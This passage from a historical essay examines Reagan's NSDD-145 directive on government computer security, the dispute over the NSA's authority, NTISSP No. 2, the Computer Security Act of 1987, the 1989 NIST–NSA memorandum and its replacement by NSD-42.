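Next, somebody has to test the system. The department can do this itself, and the NSA can do it only if the secretary of transportation lets its staff in. The secretary may also turn down requests for information unrelated to the directive. But the department has to carry out the policies and supply the information that the directive calls for, as far as the law allows. It also cannot veto lawful monitoring of its official telephone lines once the NSA has given notice.

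The directive set no penalty for disobedience. A department that did not comply might face criticism in the NTISSC's annual evaluation or awkward questions about its telecommunications budget, but the system depended heavily on cooperation.

### Changes from the first draft

The working group's draft of September 1983 had the same basic structure as the signed directive. The main differences were these:

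| Subject | White House draft, September 1983 | White House text, September 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified government information | Covered if its loss could harm the national interest or "the rights of U.S. persons" | Covered if its loss could harm the national security interest |
| Private systems | The government takes steps to identify them and encourages protection | The government encourages, advises and, where appropriate, assists the owners, including in identifying them |
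| Steering Group | Four members | Seven members |
| NTISSC | Sixteen members, six from Defense; the Steering Group picks the chairman | 22 members, ten from Defense; an assistant secretary of defense is chairman |
| NBS computer security standards | The NSA's director approves them | The Steering Group approves them |
| Monitoring of agencies' telecommunications | No duty to give notice | The NSA must tell the head of the agency |

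The change in the first row removed a large amount of personal information from the directive's scope. Reed gave the Social Security Administration's earnings records as an example of sensitive information that the signed directive did not cover. The first draft would almost certainly have covered them, since losing them would affect people's privacy. The change kept a military agency away from very personal files but also left them outside the new protection. The White House's later, undated draft still referred to the rights of US persons, so the change came fairly late.

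In 1983 the Steering Group consisted of the national security adviser, the secretary of defense, the director of central intelligence and an associate director from the budget office. The undated draft added the secretaries of state and the treasury and replaced the associate director with the budget director. The signed text added the attorney general, possibly in response to the CIA reviewers, who had suggested referring their legal doubts about private information to him.

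Between the first draft and the signed directive, the NSA lost its formal final say over NBS standards but gained a broader general power to approve standards and equipment. That power had appeared in a clause about cryptography, and the signed text extended it to the security of telecommunications and computers as a whole.

### Kaplan's description of its reach

Kaplan writes that the directive put the NSA "in charge of securing all computer servers and networks in the United States". Later in the chapter, he says this included business and personal computers, and that the agency would have overseen their compliance with security standards.

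This misdescribes the text. If a trucking company had owned the database of hazardous shipments, the government could have offered advice and perhaps some equipment, and the company could have declined both. Federal standards legally bound only federal agencies, although the drafters hoped that businesses would adopt them voluntarily. The drafters also became more careful about this over time, as both earlier drafts aimed to improve the nation's capabilities for securing these systems, while the signed text referred only to the government's. Even inside the government, the head of each agency remained responsible for that agency's security.

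Kaplan's version is closer to what some critics feared the directive might become. In 1987 the GAO recalled its earlier concern about the directive's "open-ended scope", but that concern was about Defense Department involvement in government information unrelated to national security, not about every computer in the country. A company that wanted government contracts might have found the NSA's encouragement hard to ignore, but that is a much weaker power than Kaplan describes.

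### Classification and release

Kaplan is right that the directive was confidential. The White House's covering memorandum of 17 September 1984, which is among the papers in CIA's *SIG(I) on CI and Security Matters* (1985), describes the attached directive as Confidential, and the pages have the same marking. But the paragraphs now public are each marked "(U)", for unclassified. A document normally takes the classification of its most secret part, so another part must have been confidential.

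That was probably section 12. The numbering of the White House text jumps from 11 to 13, and a transcription of the directive notes deleted material at that point. In the White House's undated draft, section 12 covered the advisory committee on foreign property that the CIA reviewers had complained about. The missing section may have dealt with the same subject, but the draft marked that provision as unclassified, so this is only a guess.

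The rest of the directive became public quickly. By 27 June 1985, little more than nine months after Reagan signed it, Reed was quoting from it and listing the members of its committees in testimony that the GAO released publicly. The CIA's copy from December 1985 was still marked "Confidential". A National Security Council official later declassified the Reagan Library's copy, on which "Confidential" is struck out and replaced with "Unclassified".

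## The fight over the NSA's authority

The GAO at first viewed NSDD-145 fairly favorably. Testifying to Dan Glickman's House subcommittee on 27 June 1985, Reed called the directive "a positive step" in protecting information that affected national security. After talking to officials who helped write it, he reported that issuing it at all had been "an uphill struggle".

Most of Reed's reservations concerned civilian agencies. Earlier laws had already made the OMB, the Commerce Department and the General Services Administration responsible for the security of federal computers, and the officials traditionally responsible seemed to be taking a "wait-and-see" attitude. Reed expected confusion about whose rules applied. He also thought that the number of military organisations on the NTISSC could cause trouble, because by tradition the military should not interfere unnecessarily in civilian agencies'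 work.

But Reed also complained that the directive left out sensitive information unrelated to national security. He wanted somebody to protect that information too, though he warned that extending NSDD-145 to cover it would raise political and social objections. The White House extended the directive anyway sixteen months later.

### Early objections in Congress

Glickman's subcommittee spent the whole day on the NSA's role. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (1987) summarised this hearing and several later ones in its report on the bill that became the Computer Security Act. Donald Latham, who chaired the NTISSC, appeared with two NSA officials. They argued that federal agencies were not coordinating their security and that the NSA had the experience to coordinate it for them. Latham also mentioned new controls to stop "so-called hackers" from playing havoc with government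 data.

Glickman objected to how the White House had made the policy. He said that an ordinary regulation needs public notice, but a president may avoid that and congressional oversight by labeling the same document a national security directive. The OMB had released its own draft rules on federal computer security for public comment that March. Robert Conley, who had worked on the policy at the Treasury, replied in October that "we invited all of the government agencies to attend the meetings". At the same hearing, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services said he had neither seen the directive nor had any input. Both may have been right, since an invitation to a large department may not reach its inspector general.

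Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat on the House Government Operations Committee, had a more personal stake because he had written the Brooks Act of 1965, which gave the NBS its authority over federal computer standards. NSDD-145 conflicted with that act. "NSA has a propensity and a tendency to classify everything," he told the subcommittee. When Brooks's own committee took up the directive on 18 September 1985, Latham assured it that NSDD-145 covered only information affecting national security.

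### NTISSP No. 2 and the database companies

On 29 October 1986 John Poindexter, by then the national security adviser, issued NTISSP No. 2, the *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information*. It defined information as sensitive if its disclosure, loss, misuse, alteration or destruction could harm national security "or other Federal Government interests". Those last words contradicted Latham's assurance. The other interests included, but were not limited to, economic, financial, industrial, agricultural, technological and law enforcement information, as well as personal and commercial information that citizens had given to the government. Raymond Kammer, the deputy director of the NBS, told Congress that "no data that anyone would spend money on" fell outside the definition.

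Socolar (1987) explained why the policy was so broad in *The Computer Security Act of 1987*, testimony to Brooks's subcommittee. Officials believed that foreign intelligence services, including those of allies, could enter American databases and intercept unclassified messages. These services might assemble a secret from harmless facts, take technology for their own companies, or find out what an American agency or corporation was planning. Much of that harm would be commercial, so a definition limited to defense and foreign relations would not have covered it.

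The rest of the policy was milder than its definition. Each agency head decided what was sensitive, protection had to match the risk, and the NSA was to help assess threats "when requested". The policy applied to contractors that handled such information, but the released text did not give the NSA power over a private database merely because a Soviet engineer might find it useful. EPIC describes the policy as an extension of the NSA's authority over "non-government computer systems", which is an overstatement unless the phrase means only contractors' systems.

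Database companies had other grounds for alarm. In May 1986, *U.S. Seeking to Limit Access Of Soviets to Computer Data* (Schrage, 1986) reported in *The Washington Post* that the Pentagon wanted to restrict foreign access to commercial as well as government databases, possibly through licences. The White House did not announce NTISSP No. 2. According to *Making waves*, a January 1987 article in *Physics Today*, the first public hint came on 11 November, when Diane Fountaine, who worked for Latham, spoke to the Information Industry Association in New York. She told the database publishers that the government would protect information and that the question was where it would apply the controls.

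*Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* (1987), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, quotes a slightly different version from a draft transcript. The office thought she had meant to reassure her listeners that the restrictions were for Soviet users, but they were not reassured. Jack Simpson, president of Mead Data Central, which ran the LEXIS and NEXIS databases, recalled members asking how they could possibly police their customers.

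At about the same time, according to a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, representatives of the FBI, the CIA and the NSA visited commercial database firms and asked how they might control who subscribed. This account is probably reliable, because officials from the NSA and the Defense Department reviewed drafts of the study. (Willis Ware, who had advised the writers of *WarGames*, sat on its advisory panel.) Although the officials only asked questions, a visit from these agencies soon after an unannounced policy would worry most companies.

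### The withdrawal

Frank Carlucci, Poindexter's successor, rescinded NTISSP No. 2 on 16 March 1987, less than five months after it was issued. Howard Baker, Reagan's new chief of staff, told Brooks by letter the next day.

The House committee attributed the withdrawal partly to opposition from database companies, banks, scientists and civil liberties groups, and recorded that Carlucci acted after negotiating with the committees handling the bill. Physics Today's *In rough waters. White House cancels controls on databases* (1987) puts more weight on the Iran-contra affair, the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran that had cost Poindexter his job. The Tower Commission, which investigated the White House's role in the affair, had just criticized the administration's obsession with secrecy. On the day of Baker's letter, Poindexter appeared before Brooks's committee and invoked his right not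 to incriminate himself. The two explanations seem compatible, since the opposition made the policy politically damaging, while the scandal removed its sponsor and left the White House reluctant to defend another secretive policy.

Carlucci's decision removed the definition but left NSDD-145 in force. Late in 1987, Agres reported in *Fight Looms Over Control Of U.S. Data* that the administration still had not revised the directive that gave the NSA its leading role.

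### The arguments for and against the NSA

The NSA's best argument was its expertise. Kammer, whose agency stood to gain from the bill, conceded that the NSA had technical skills that the NBS lacked and was unlikely to acquire. Civilian agencies clearly needed help. When the GAO surveyed 25 computer systems in 17 civilian agencies in 1985, it found that all the systems were vulnerable and only two had adequate training.

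Critics mostly accepted that the NSA was more skilled, but they thought it could give advice without being in charge. The GAO's findings also suggest that the NSA's skills were not always the ones civilian agencies needed. Some systems did not require users to change their passwords regularly, and many agencies did not assess risk systematically. An American Bar Association survey found that insiders were the most likely culprits in computer fraud, and encryption does little to stop a dishonest employee with a valid password.

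Latham and General William Odom, the NSA's director, also wanted a single program. At a hearing on 26 February 1987, Odom said the bill would create "a duplication" of work the NSA was already doing. Kammer replied that the two agencies would complement each other and that the bill would remove a potential conflict between them, though he admitted that no conflict had arisen. The Office of Technology Assessment had a better reply, which was that civilian users often cared most about whether their records were accurate and wanted security that was cheap and easy to use, while the NSA was mainly worried about foreign intelligence services. A single standard written by the NSA would probably have guarded against foreign intelligence services better than it met the needs of civilian users.

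NSDD-145's argument that unclassified facts can become sensitive when combined, which supporters called the "mosaic", is harder to dismiss. Simpson told Congress that no "magical transformation" occurs when somebody enters unclassified information into a computer. That is true of a single item, but not of thousands that a computer can search together. But the mosaic argument has no obvious limit, since almost any fact could be part of some mosaic.

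Jerry Berman of the American Civil Liberties Union proposed a simpler rule: "If it's classified, protect it." Free Government Information's *Hearing On Sensitive But Not Classified Information (1987)* quotes librarians who took a similar view at a federal hearing in May 1987. They wanted the government to classify sensitive material so that they did not have to decide which readers could see it. This rule would at least have made officials justify each secret, but it does not help with a mosaic made entirely from public sources.

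Critics also feared that security measures would end up limiting public information. Latham said "sensitive" only meant that the information needed some protection, and was not a new level of classification. Socolar agreed that the label did not itself determine who could see a file, but he thought restrictions would inevitably follow once an agency applied security measures to it. Socolar's view seems right, especially for databases that anybody could search.

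The broadest objection was to military control. Brooks called NSDD-145 and NTISSP No. 2 "an unprecedented expansion of the military's influence into our society". Socolar used the milder word "worrisome". Latham answered that the Steering Group at the top of the structure was entirely civilian. This was accurate, but the group included the secretary of defense and the director of central intelligence. By the House committee's count, defense and intelligence agencies also had 12 of the 22 votes on the NTISSC.

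The NSA had a conflict of interest. It gathered intelligence partly by exploiting other people's weak security, and according to Kaplan, some of its managers had preferred to leave holes unfixed. In 1986 the agency announced that from 1988 it would stop certifying for government use products that relied on the Data Encryption Standard. The NBS had adopted this encryption method in 1977 with the NSA's help, and many private encryption standards relied on it. The NSA offered its own secret designs instead. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, some in industry worried that these designs might let the NSA eavesdrop on corporate communications.

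Nobody had shown that the new designs contained a deliberate flaw, but outsiders could not easily check a secret design for one. Defense Department sources told the office that some security technology had to stay secret because revealing it could damage intelligence operations. That may well have been true, but it also meant that the NSA would weigh its own intelligence needs whenever it decided what to give a bank or a civilian agency, which was the critics' complaint.

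### The Computer Security Act

Glickman had introduced a bill on computer security training in 1985, but it failed to get the two-thirds majority it needed under a fast-track procedure. He and Brooks introduced a stronger bill on 6 January 1987, which happened to be numbered H.R. 145.

The bill made the NBS responsible for security standards for sensitive information in most unclassified federal computer systems. The secretary of commerce would issue the standards and could make them compulsory. The NBS had to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines, but only where the NBS judged that they suited civilian needs. The president could overrule a standard, but he could not delegate that power and had to notify Congress promptly. Each agency had to identify its sensitive systems within six months, write a security plan for each within a year, and train its staff.

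The NSA kept its role in classified systems. The bill also excluded some unclassified systems from the NBS's standards, mainly those used for intelligence, codebreaking, military command and weapons. The NSA would receive copies of agencies' security plans for comment and have at least one seat on a new advisory board. The House committee said the bill would cancel NSDD-145's authority over systems containing unclassified information.

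The bill defined sensitive information almost as broadly as Poindexter had, covering anything that could harm "the national interest or the conduct of Federal programs" or personal privacy. A witness from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which supported the bill, complained about this breadth. But the bill used the definition for a narrower purpose, to tell the NBS what its standards should protect. The committee added that nothing in the bill gave agencies a new reason to refuse Freedom of Information Act requests or any power over privately owned information. Socolar had asked for the Freedom of Information Act protection in February.

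The administration gave way in stages. Latham and Odom were still criticizing the bill in February, but on 12 May the budget director, James Miller, offered to support it if Congress accepted some changes. He agreed that the NSA's guidelines would be advisory. He also wanted agencies to be able to ask the president to review a Commerce Department standard on national security grounds, an issue that arose again two years later.

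The House passed the bill in June 1987 and the Senate approved it shortly before adjourning for the year. It became Public Law 100-235 on 8 January 1988. Kenneth Allen of the Information Industry Association said the law did not address all of the industry's concerns but was "a tremendous step forward" (Agres, 1988, *Law Sets Up Nonmilitary Data Rules*).

The law gave the NBS new duties, but the bureau lacked the NSA's skills. Socolar, who supported the bill, had warned that the bureau would need to become much more capable. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the new duties would cost only $4 million to $5 million a year.

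### The 1989 memorandum

The NBS, renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, soon made an agreement with the NSA on how to carry out the law. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Commerce Department to Protect Sensitive Information* (1989), the NSA's director, Vice Admiral William Studeman, and NIST's acting director signed it in late March 1989. The acting director, Kammer, had told Congress two years earlier that the law would remove the potential for conflict.

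Socolar (1989), in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, described the memorandum's terms to Brooks's subcommittee. The two agencies would set up a working group with three members from each. Before NIST disclosed any new technical method for protecting sensitive information, the group would review it for consistency with national security. If the agencies could not agree within 60 days, either could take the matter to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and it could then go through the National Security Council to the president. NIST could not act until the dispute was settled.

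This gave the NSA a way to delay a civilian standard it disliked. The 1987 law let the president overrule a standard after the secretary of commerce had issued it, and required him to tell Congress. Under the memorandum, he might stop one before it was issued, possibly without Congress ever hearing about it. NIST told the GAO that the review applied only to proposed research projects, not to finished standards. Socolar replied that even reviewing research projects would give the NSA a significant part in work Congress had assigned to NIST.

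NIST also agreed to accept the NSA's security ratings of computer systems without re-evaluating the systems, and to ask for the NSA's help on all matters of cryptography. Some of this was probably sensible for an agency with little money and few cryptographers. But Socolar was struck by how much influence the NSA appeared to keep, "an influence the act was designed to diminish". He acknowledged that the secretary of commerce, whom the memorandum did not legally bind, might still exercise firm control. EPIC, more harshly, describes the memorandum as an attempt to transfer NIST's authority back to the NSA. The working group's rules support Socolar's more cautious criticism better, since they let the NSA obstruct NIST's standards but not write them.

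### National Security Directive 42

President George H. W. Bush replaced NSDD-145 on 5 July 1990 with National Security Directive 42, the National Security Council's *National Policy for the Security of National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems* (1990). The new directive kept much of the old structure. The secretary of defense remained the Executive Agent, the NSA's director remained the National Manager, and the NTISSC kept the same 22 seats under a new name.

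The important change was that the new directive covered only "national security systems", which meant those containing classified information and the intelligence, military and weapons systems that Congress had excluded from the NBS's standards. The National Manager still approved "all standards, techniques, systems, and equipment", but only for these systems. Another clause denied the whole structure any authority over the security of other systems. Policies from the NSDD-145 period could continue, except for computers covered by the 1987 law. NIST (1991) explained in a bulletin for federal agencies that the law and the new directive together had clarified the division of responsibilities. However, the released text of the directive does not mention the 1989 memorandum, so the NSA's influence through the working group could continue.

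The NTISSC was formed, though people sometimes say it wasn't. Latham testified as its chairman, and it was issuing rules after the withdrawal of NTISSP No. 2. Its *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection* (1987), dated 15 July, set a minimum level of protection for computers run by executive agencies and their contractors. Its guidance on office computers, *NTISSAM COMPUSEC/1-87* (1987), covered sensitive but unclassified information as well as classified information.

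Computer security remained an issue in high-level politics in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Congress passed a law on it in 1987 and held hearings on the memorandum in 1989, and the president signed a new directive in 1990. According to EPIC, the NIST–NSA working group then developed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device whose keys the government could obtain. The chip caused another public fight in 1993. Senior officials may have paid less attention to break-ins during these years, but they kept arguing about who should be in charge.

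The division of 1990 still broadly holds in 2026, with a third agency added. NIST writes security standards for civilian federal systems, and the NSA's director is the National Manager for national security systems. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, the Department of Homeland Security oversees how civilian agencies protect their systems and can issue binding orders to them. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has done this work since 2018.
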